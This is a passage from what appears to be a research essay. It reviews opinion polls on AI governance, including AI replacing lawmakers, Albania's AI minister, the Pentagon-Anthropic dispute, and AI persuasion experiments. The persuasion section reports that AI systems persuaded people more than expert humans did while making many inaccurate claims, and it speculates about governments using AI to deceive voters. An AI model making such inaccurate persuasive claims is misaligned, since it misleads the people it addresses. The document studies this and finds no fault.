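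Smaller studies have similar findings on oversight. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2024 survey in Portugal by Martinho, which found that transparency and strong regulation were the most important sources of trust in the government's use of AI. If people trust government AI partly because someone supervises it, a leader who dismissed the supervisors would lose some of that trust. The same review describes an experiment in Japan by Aoki, in which people trusted government chatbots more for simple, structured services. Approval of a chatbot that answers questions about forms is therefore weak evidence that people would accept AI in parole decisions, policing or lawmaking.

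### The poll on replacing lawmakers

Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute asked likely American voters aged 18 to 39 about moving most policy decisions from lawmakers to AI. The question began "If AI continues to improve", according to The Washington Times (2025). The survey found that 41% supported the idea, including 21% who strongly supported it, and 49% opposed it, including 35% who strongly opposed it.

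Another question was about giving an AI system the authority to determine people's rights, including rights to speech, religious practice and property. Thirty-six per cent supported this and 56% opposed it. Conservatives were the most willing to let AI make both kinds of decision.

| Would give AI authority over | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most policy decisions | 55% | 45% | 28% |
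| The rights of individuals and families | 50% | 34% | 25% |

Donald Kendal, the Heartland director who commented on the results, thinks conservatives are more cynical about institutions and so more open to radical reform. Dislike of the government of the day can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress at the time. If people had wanted AI mainly to get rid of politicians they opposed, liberals should have been more supportive. Another possibility is more relevant to the hypothetical president. The proposal took power from lawmakers and did not mention the president, so some conservatives may have imagined Donald Trump staying in office with an AI system in place of Congress. Others may have imagined no politicians at all. We can't tell from the answers how many pictured each.

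The sponsor, Heartland, is a free-market think tank and had an interest in a startling result. Kendal, whom The Washington Times describes as the head of Heartland's Socialism Research Center, presented the findings as a danger to "personal autonomy and liberty", and a high figure makes that warning more newsworthy. This interest may help explain why the questions were so sweeping, though it is no reason to think that anyone falsified the numbers.

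The opening condition also influenced the answers. Respondents had to imagine that AI had improved, and they could picture a system as wise and honest as they liked. Many may have been agreeing that a perfect ruler would be better than Congress. The question did not cover what would happen if the system made a serious mistake, or whether voters could later take the power back.

Support was also suspiciously similar for three very different proposals: 41% for AI control of policy, 36% for control of rights and 35% for control of the world's largest armies. The same enthusiasts may have supported all three, but inattentive respondents who agree with whatever they are asked would produce the same pattern. A question about an absurd proposal would have shown how many respondents were answering this way. The Washington Times overstated the opposition when it reported that at least six in ten respondents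 opposed these ideas. That is true only if undecided respondents are counted as opponents and the 59% on policy is rounded up.

### Algorithms in parliament

IE University in Spain has asked similar questions of adults of all ages in several countries. Its *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) reports that a quarter of the roughly 2,500 adults surveyed in eight European countries would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. In the results the university published in 2021, 51% of European respondents favoured reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an algorithm, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021).

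The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't show that support doubled in two years. The earlier question compared AI with politicians in general. The later one combined an algorithm with a cut in the number of politicians, which many people would like regardless of who or what took the seats. In Ecuador's 2025 referendum, for example, Noboa's proposal for a smaller legislature lost by a smaller margin than his other three proposals. Pérez-Ortiz's *Will AI replace policymakers?* describes the algorithm in the question as one that would use a citizen's data to serve that citizen's interests as well as possible. Respondents who said yes might have wanted fewer politicians, or a representative who could never betray them, without having thought much about AI.

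The 51% also combines countries with very different results. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% of respondents in the United Kingdom, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany opposed the idea. The survey had 2,769 respondents in 11 countries, some of them outside Europe. If they were divided evenly, each country had about 250, and sampling error could move a national figure by six points either way. The difference between Germany and the Netherlands could therefore easily be due to sampling error, but the British figure is clearly higher.

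Younger people were more supportive here too. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* reports support of over 60% among Europeans aged 25 to 34. A poll of people under 40, like Heartland's, probably gives a higher figure than a poll of all adults would.

TechCentral quotes Diego Rubio, then executive director of the IE University centre that ran the survey, as saying that the preference for AI "probably relates to the growing mistrust citizens feel towards governments and politicians". This is plausible but not certain. A survey could test it by checking whether the people who distrust politicians most are also the keenest on AI, and whether other characteristics explain the link.

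The Rutgers team found far less support in the United States for letting unsupervised AI decide matters such as parole and hiring, perhaps because people can easily picture such decisions going wrong. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that survey results on AI depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they ask and when. They add that these surveys starkly underrepresent the Global South, which includes many countries with weak institutions.

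### Albania's AI minister

Albania is a useful place to look for the effect of distrust because its people see corruption as widespread and its government has offered AI as a remedy. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and oversee public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys goods and services. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports his promise that Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție* relays a later New York Times interview in which Rama said that fair dealing is hard in "a country of cousins".

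Diella began as a chatbot on the state's online services portal. Antena 3 reports that it helps people apply for documents online, so they no longer need to bribe an official for a quick appointment. Citizens can notice this benefit for themselves, but the larger promise about tenders is still unfulfilled. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency said the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026).

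Prosecutors allege that managers at the agency that built and runs Diella rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and that the contracts were worth tens of millions of euros. The agency's director is under house arrest. There is no evidence so far that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme. But even software that cannot take bribes offers little protection against corruption if the people who configure it are open to bribery. ABC Color reports that Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the news agency EFE that an AI system is only as reliable as the people who manage it.

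The presidential decrees that appointed Albania's government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition legislators asked the constitutional court to strike those provisions down, but it rejected the request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court held that Diella is a platform with no legal personality, that nobody had appointed it to the cabinet, and that technology cannot create or transfer powers that the constitution gives to officials. Two dissenting judges would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

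In the terms used for the polls, Rama advertised the first proposal, in which AI makes decisions in place of people. The court's ruling describes the second, in which officials use AI and remain answerable for it. A critic writing for European Western Balkans (2025) feared something closer to the third, calling the AI minister an extension of Rama's authoritarian style in a country where the ruling party had already captured nearly all state institutions. The court heard the case and set limits on the use of AI, which is some evidence against this bleak view, although the ruling left Rama in charge of the system.

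No published poll seems to have asked Albanians what they think of Diella. The nearest evidence is a regional survey from September 2026. According to Tirana Times' *RCC Survey* (2026), 92.1% of Albanians said corruption was widespread, compared with an average of 76.5% across the six Western Balkan economies. The Albanian figure was 86.6% a year earlier, according to Albeu's *BIRN* (2026). Albanians have also held mass protests since May 2026, at first against a tourist resort in a protected area and then against corruption more broadly. Prosecutors brought cases against several senior politicians over the same period, which may have made corruption more visible without making it more common. Even so, having an AI minister for a year does not appear to have made people think the state was less corrupt.

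Albania therefore shows that distrust of officials makes AI attractive to a politician who needs an answer to corruption, but whether it makes AI attractive to citizens is still unknown. Social Europe's *Albania’s AI Minister Cannot Fix What Citizens No Longer Trust* argues that many Albanians saw the appointment as an empty gesture because they distrusted the government that made it. If that is right, people who think officials are corrupt may like the idea of replacing them with software, but for the same reason refuse to believe that those officials will install honest software. A system that demonstrably cut corruption might still win them over, but Diella has not yet run the tenders that would test this.

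If such a system reliably exposed bribes, it might have the same effect as the honest judge in the bribery model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Bribery would be less likely to succeed, so the poor would have less reason to abolish checks on the president. This holds only if the president cannot tamper with the software, because otherwise the rich could bribe him to have it altered. Successful anti-corruption AI could also reduce support for checks, because citizens who believed the system was incorruptible might see no further need for auditors or courts. Rama has not made that argument. When he announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, he said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process manually, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

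### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people would accept weaker checks on a government that controls advanced AI. The British study comes closest because, in one version, an AI system's decisions were very hard to appeal. The table shows the average feeling of lost control on a scale from 1 to 7, and also lists the group that the study did not include.

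| Who does the work | Appeals not mentioned | Appeals very difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 | Not tested |
| AI system | 4.50 | 5.36 |

Where AI did the work, the paragraph about appeals added 0.86 points. The study had no group that read about human officials whose decisions were just as hard to appeal, so it can't show whether AI changes how people feel about losing a check. If such a group had averaged 5.00, the loss of appeals would have added 0.86 points there too, and AI would have made no difference. An average of 4.60 would mean that people mind the loss more when AI makes the decisions, while 5.30 would mean that they mind it less, which would support the concern that AI would make citizens more willing to give up checks. The findings of Wuttke and colleagues are compatible with any of these results.

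Even if the experiment had included the missing group, it would have concerned a taxpayer's right to a human review, a much smaller matter than a president's freedom from the courts. A direct test would vary both a president's use of AI and the courts' power to overrule him. It would also state his party and ask respondents how they would vote on his proposal to remove that power. Showing some respondents evidence that his government had cut crime or waiting times would help separate the appeal of AI from the appeal of good results.

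Until someone runs such a test, the Rasmussen Reports and IE University polls about replacing politicians with AI are a poor substitute, because they group together supporters whose reasons can lead to opposite views of the president. A voter who wants an AI legislature because she distrusts every politician would presumably not want a politician to own it. Another voter, who supports the idea because he is tired of debates, committees and lawsuits and wants someone to get things done, may well be content with a president who has the AI and can act without checks.

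A survey could help show whether support for giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm comes from distrust in politicians or from acceptance of unchecked power. It would ask the same people IE University's question about the algorithm and Pew Research Center's question about an unchecked strong leader. If most supporters of the algorithm rejected the strong leader, the 51% support for the algorithm in Europe would mainly reflect distrust in politicians, and a president who asked for unchecked control of AI could expect little backing from those supporters.

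## Opinion in 2025 and 2026 on who should control AI

In the polls on replacing politicians with AI, respondents had to imagine a system with no owner. In early 2026, the US military and one of its suppliers had a dispute over who controls an AI system, and several groups soon commissioned polls about it. Those polls, along with others on regulation, give some idea of how much control over AI people would let a government have.

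### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude AI models in March 2025. That September, it insisted on having them for all lawful uses. Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. This account comes from a court petition by the company, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises.

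The Pentagon held that a private vendor should not dictate how the military uses technology it has bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic argued current models are too unreliable to make lethal decisions and worried about the effects of AI surveillance on society. Each side has a democratic argument. Nobody elected Anthropic, and an army that needs a supplier's permission is partly under private control. But restricting the military to "all lawful uses" is a weak limit if legislators wrote the law before a machine could read everyone's messages.

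When the talks were failing, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to make Anthropic provide its technology. Instead, on 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Military contractors would have to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

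The department issued two designations, each under a different law, and the courts have disagreed about them. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She pointed out that Hegseth had wanted to compel Anthropic to supply a product only days before he called the company a danger, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

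In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the law depends on what a company does, not on its motives, and that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. The dissenting judge thought a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

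Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

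The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other systems by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said the company forbids battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader restrictions than the two limits Anthropic describes. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes the interview, also reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

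In the dispute, the executive faced limits from both the courts, which have a constitutional duty to restrain it, and Anthropic, which had only a contract and could drop its restrictions at any time. Someone who sided with the company might want limits on the government in general, or might just distrust this president.

### What Americans thought of the dispute

Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, on 25 February. This was two days before Trump's order, so respondents were judging the government's threats, not its later actions. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 50% of those aware of the dispute thought penalising Anthropic was government overreach and would set a dangerous precedent, while 35% thought it necessary for national security. The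 memo also gives figures of 47% and 29%, which probably cover all respondents. Of the Democrats who knew of the dispute, 57% saw overreach, while Republicans favoured the penalties by 44% to 39%.

Two more polls followed between 6 and 8 March. Data for Progress surveyed 1,251 likely voters online for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against government surveillance. Demand Progress published the results in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president had already signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's decision (Rocco, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The full questions and answers are in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026).

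The table shows the questions that bear most directly on the government's power over AI.

| Sponsor | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 35% | 45% |
| ITIF | Make companies give the military full access, instead of letting them restrict uses | 29% | 53% |
| Demand Progress | Let the government compel unrestricted access for military operations | Not published | 53% |
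| Demand Progress | Let the government compel unrestricted access to analyse citizens' personal data | Not published | 66% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Let the government use AI to track citizens' communications and movements continuously | 24% | 62% |

More people opposed each of these powers than supported it, and opposition was strongest where the government would use AI on citizens. Demand Progress and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which sponsored polls, had an interest in that result. Their interest probably doesn't explain all of it, since the gaps are large and all three polls found more opposition than support.

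In ITIF's poll, Republicans and Democrats disagreed about using emergency laws against AI companies, with 54% of Republicans in support and 29% opposed, compared with 28% of Democrats in support and 57% opposed. Yet similar shares of Republicans (71%) and Democrats (74%) agreed that it is unconstitutional to monitor Americans with AI without a court's warrant. Since the two Republican majorities add up to 125%, at least a quarter of Republicans must have held both views. They would let the president override a company but still wanted him to need a judge's approval to monitor citizens. That approval would matter more if the president obtained unrestricted access to the technology, because the company could no longer refuse.

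Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked what the government should do about a company that refuses to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Forty-one per cent said the government should negotiate limits, 12% said it should require the company to allow those uses, and 16% said it should ban the company from doing business in the United States. The other 31% were unsure. The options did not include a law passed by Congress, so respondents could not say that neither the president nor the company should decide.

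Many respondents knew little about the subject. In ITIF's poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. In the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, 29% agreed that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to kill without a human making the final decision, but only about 13% opposed requiring a human operator's approval. These answers are inconsistent, so some respondents probably misread one of the questions or answered without much thought.

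Support for surveillance also seems to depend heavily on how a pollster describes it. In March, 45% of the 1,397 adults polled by Quinnipiac University supported the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes" and 44% opposed it, according to *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The description did not mention American citizens, so some people may have pictured foreign enemies. A president who wanted such powers would presumably describe them in Quinnipiac's terms and not as the continuous tracking of Americans.

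Quinnipiac's youngest respondents, born between 1997 and 2008, opposed this surveillance by 58% to 36%, while baby boomers supported it by 53% to 36%. In IE University's survey, younger Europeans were more in favor than older ones of giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. The two surveys covered different countries and were five years apart, but together they suggest that young people can favor replacing politicians with AI while opposing officials' use of AI to watch people. If so, the 41% of young American voters who would give AI authority over most policy may not readily support a president who controls it.

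### The demand for regulation

Most Americans think the government should do more about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 adults, mostly the same people, in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI in the first survey and 68% in the second. The increase could be due to chance. In the second survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, and only 8% of all respondents said it had done too much. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% thought the government was not doing enough, up from 69% in April 2025.

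By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll by the Associated Press and NORC. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Majorities of both parties held this view, though Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast.

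These opinions may have little effect on votes. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which AI came last among 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about. The poll was for a group founded by Alex Bores, a failed congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. He had reason to hope that AI would rank higher, which makes the result more believable. If AI affects votes so little, a president could take more control of it than his voters want without losing many of them.

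The experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* is the best evidence from outside the United States. In December 2025 the researchers surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

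Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, but their preference for government over firms was only roughly 3 points. Most people therefore seem to care much more about the purpose of the rules than about who writes them. This could help a leader who wants control of AI, if he can persuade voters that he will use it to keep them safe.

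The preference for government came from respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. The researchers note earlier work suggesting that people turn to private bodies where the state is poorly equipped to govern a complex technology. If that is right, weak institutions could make citizens less willing to put the government in charge of AI. But the differences between countries are small, the countries differ in many other ways, and people in China may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they would prefer someone other than the government to decide.

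People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred government to firms more strongly than other respondents did. In the bribery model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the poor majority strengthens the president because it fears the rich. The experiment is a weak test of that model, since it did not mention a president or the removal of checks. Still, if ordinary people already saw the state as their protector against rich technology companies, they would probably prefer government at least as strongly as the well-off do.

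### Law or presidential discretion

People who want AI regulated could want a law or a stronger president. Congress could require companies to test their models and let them appeal to the courts, or the president could order his officials to take over any model he judged dangerous. A person who told Annenberg that the government had done too little might have welcomed either.

Other survey questions also don't specify which part of government would control AI. In the seven-country experiment, "government authorities" could mean a parliament, an independent regulator or the president's office. In the spring, Annenberg found that 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI and 15% wanted the states to do so, with 33% unsure. That question distinguishes federal from state government but doesn't distinguish Congress from the president. Even the near-universal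 wish for AI to stay under human control is compatible with an unchecked executive, since AI controlled by a president alone would still be under human control.

ITIF's poll gives better evidence on surveillance. Forty-six per cent of respondents said the government should be able to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a court's warrant. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to say so (51% against 45%). These respondents wanted a legal check on officials, not just good behaviour from them. Demand Progress found a similar attitude to an existing law that allows some surveillance without a warrant. Only 12% of likely voters wanted Congress to renew it without changes.

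The question about emergency laws is harder to interpret because respondents who supported using them may have seen them either as ordinary law or as a way around it. Congress passes these laws, but they let a president decide when to use them and often give him wide discretion. The partisan split suggests that many respondents were thinking mainly of the president who would use them, as Americans did when a 2024 poll by the Associated Press and NORC asked about a named future president.

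Pollsters could easily separate support for government control of AI under law from support for control at the president's discretion. They could describe a rule requiring AI companies to share their models with the government, then randomly assign respondents to three groups. One would read that Congress had passed the rule, another that the president had ordered it, and the third that the president had ordered it and courts could not review the order. The differences between the groups would show how much people mind the loss of each check. People may mind less if a president bypasses Congress on AI than on many other subjects. Reeves and Rogowski found Americans more willing to accept this when the subject was national security, and presidents already describe AI as a national security issue.

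### Does fear of technology companies help the executive?

Voters who fear technology companies more than the state might want a president strong enough to control those companies. In June 2026 Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether big government or "Big Tech" was the greater threat to the country's future. Fifty-two per cent said Big Tech and 47% said big government, according to *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, 35% had said Big Tech and 58% big government.

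With a sample of this size, the 5-point lead could be due to chance, but the change since 2019 is far too large for that. Trump was president both times, so the change can't be explained by voters' usual tendency to fear the government more when the other party holds the White House. But respondents had to choose one of the two threats. Someone who thought both were grave, but technology companies slightly worse, would have given the same answer as someone who trusted the government completely.

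Other polls suggest that many Americans distrust both the government and AI companies. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 60% had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance without abusing it or violating people's rights. In ITIF's poll, only 14% of respondents most trusted AI companies with decisions about AI, and no more chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board came first, with 22%, while 25% were not sure whom to trust. Leaders who seek more power try to weaken independent bodies of this kind.

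The polls also allow a rough test of whether fear of technology companies leads people to support the executive. Republicans and independents were split in Fox News's poll, so Big Tech's lead must have come mainly from Democrats. But in ITIF's poll, Democrats opposed using emergency laws against AI companies by two to one, while most Republicans supported it. The party more worried about technology companies was less willing to let the government coerce them.

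This comparison has an obvious weakness because the government was Trump's and the company in the news had defied him, which gave Democrats a partisan reason to defend it. The answers might well reverse under a Democratic president if the company were close to the Republicans. A proper test would ask the same people both questions and describe a president of their own party. For now, the evidence suggests that attitudes to the president matter more than fear of the companies.

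Anger over jobs could change this. If AI companies became enormously rich while work disappeared, a leader could tell voters that the companies had bought the legislature and that he needed to act without checks to take back the public's share. Chávez and Correa made a similar case against the oligarchies in their own countries. Some of the conditions already exist. Anthropic was worth almost two trillion dollars when its shares began trading in November 2026, and Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier.

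But so far most people expect the job losses to fall on others. Thirty per cent of employed Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI making their own job obsolete, up from 21%. Democrats, who are less likely to trust the current president, are also more worried than Republicans. In the summer, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans told Annenberg that AI would be bad for employment. A leader who wanted to exploit this anger would therefore do better to come from outside the government, as Chávez and Correa did.

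Anger at the industry has grown fastest over new data centres. The share of Americans who oppose building them in their area rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Local people can usually block a project only if someone has the power to reject it, so this anger could strengthen support for checks. It could equally attract voters to a president who promised to stop the data centres himself. Annenberg did not ask who should make the final decision.

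### The White House and AI since September 2026

In mid-September Trump rejected calls for guardrails on AI and said the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). He was resisting rules for companies and did not ask to be free of Congress or the courts, but having the president as the only guardrail would leave no protection against a president who misused AI.

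On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which has no legal force, promising to police themselves. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's case against it. Also on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in many of their documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

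Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the office that manages the federal workforce, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who calls Anthropic a risk. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

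The Force is so far a committee and has not taken any power from Congress or the courts. Part of its task is to find ways for the government to use its existing authority to respond better to AI incidents. If legislators have not made their own rules, an executive can gain a great deal of control over AI without removing any check. Citizens would then have nothing to vote on and might not notice the change, so their acquiescence would not show that they supported it.

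There appears to be no polling on the accord or the Force. The closest is the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, in which 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. This doesn't show opposition to presidential power. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, complained that Trump was letting companies "do whatever they want", so she may have wanted him to do more. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it. The president therefore can't count on as much party loyalty on AI as he usually can, but a newcomer who blames both parties could also gain support.

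Opinion could also depend on whether people see the companies and the government as rivals. The Anthropic dispute suggested that they are, but Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future warfare, makes them look like partners. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company xAI signed the White House accord, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril. A voter who wants a strong president to restrain Big Tech might be less eager for one if Big Tech's owners were advising him. Three watchdog groups have sued for access to the panel's meetings and records. On 23 November a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve those records and described the panel's work as "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026).

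## How AI could change or disguise public opinion

A government that controlled advanced AI could try to change public opinion, rather than accept it as a constraint, by having AI systems argue for weaker checks. It could also watch its critics so closely that they stopped speaking. Both would raise the acceptance that pollsters measure, but in the second case citizens would tell pollsters they accepted weaker checks while still opposing them.

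### How persuasive AI is

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. The table shows how many more points each persuader moved people than the control conversation did.

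| Persuader | Points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, were paid for their preparation time and competed for a £1,000 prize. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

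AI seems to have been more persuasive because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

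An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found the same link between claims and persuasion. It tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. But one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was less accurate when told to use facts and evidence, with 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, people who initially disagreed moved by 26.5 points, and about 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate.

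Giving the models personal information about the participant added less than one point. A government's files on its citizens may therefore be less useful for persuading them than people fear, though the files would still help it find and punish critics.

The effects fade over time. In the 2025 project, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted participants from the contest with human experts, five to ten months after they had taken part. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

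This decay is more reassuring about lasting support for a leader than about a referendum. A president who wants to abolish a court by referendum needs a majority on only one day, and the court is not automatically restored if voters later change their minds. In 2016, Bolivians voted to keep their presidential term limit by such a narrow margin that even a small, brief shift in opinion could have reversed the result.

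AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), British participants talked with an AI for about seven minutes and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it increased signatures mainly among those who already had. A leader could therefore use AI to bring existing supporters to a rally or a polling station without changing anyone's mind.

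### What the experiments say about checks

None of these experiments reports a separate result on whether AI can persuade people to weaken a court or a legislature. Two of the petitions came fairly close. One asked for seats in the British parliament to match the parties' shares of the vote, and the other opposed facial recognition. Both asked for power to be shared or restrained, so success with them does not show that AI could persuade people to concentrate it.

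*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) measured support for democratic norms among 527 Americans who either argued about politics with a chatbot or wrote an essay alone. Among people who defended their own opinions, those who argued with the chatbot came to support democratic norms less than those who wrote essays, by about a third of a standard deviation. This is weak evidence, because only 58 people wrote essays of any kind and the researchers treated the question as exploratory. The chatbot also did not argue against democratic norms. One of its topics was enlarging the Supreme Court, as Chávez's supporters did in Venezuela, but the published results do not report that topic separately.

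AI might change people's opinions more easily on constitutional questions than on familiar ones. AI's lead over human persuaders in the 2026 contest was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and few voters know much about how their country appoints judges. But most voters have firm opinions of the president who would benefit. An AI might persuade someone that a court has too much power without persuading her to give that power to a president she detests.

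A leader caught using AI to deceive might lose little public support. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) told some of 4,451 Americans about deceptive uses of AI by the Democrats or by the Republicans. Neither party's favourability fell significantly, even among its opponents. People disapproved of the deception, but they responded by supporting stricter rules on AI, including a ban on developing it. An executive could present such rules as a reason to take control of the technology.

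### From paid conversations to real campaigns

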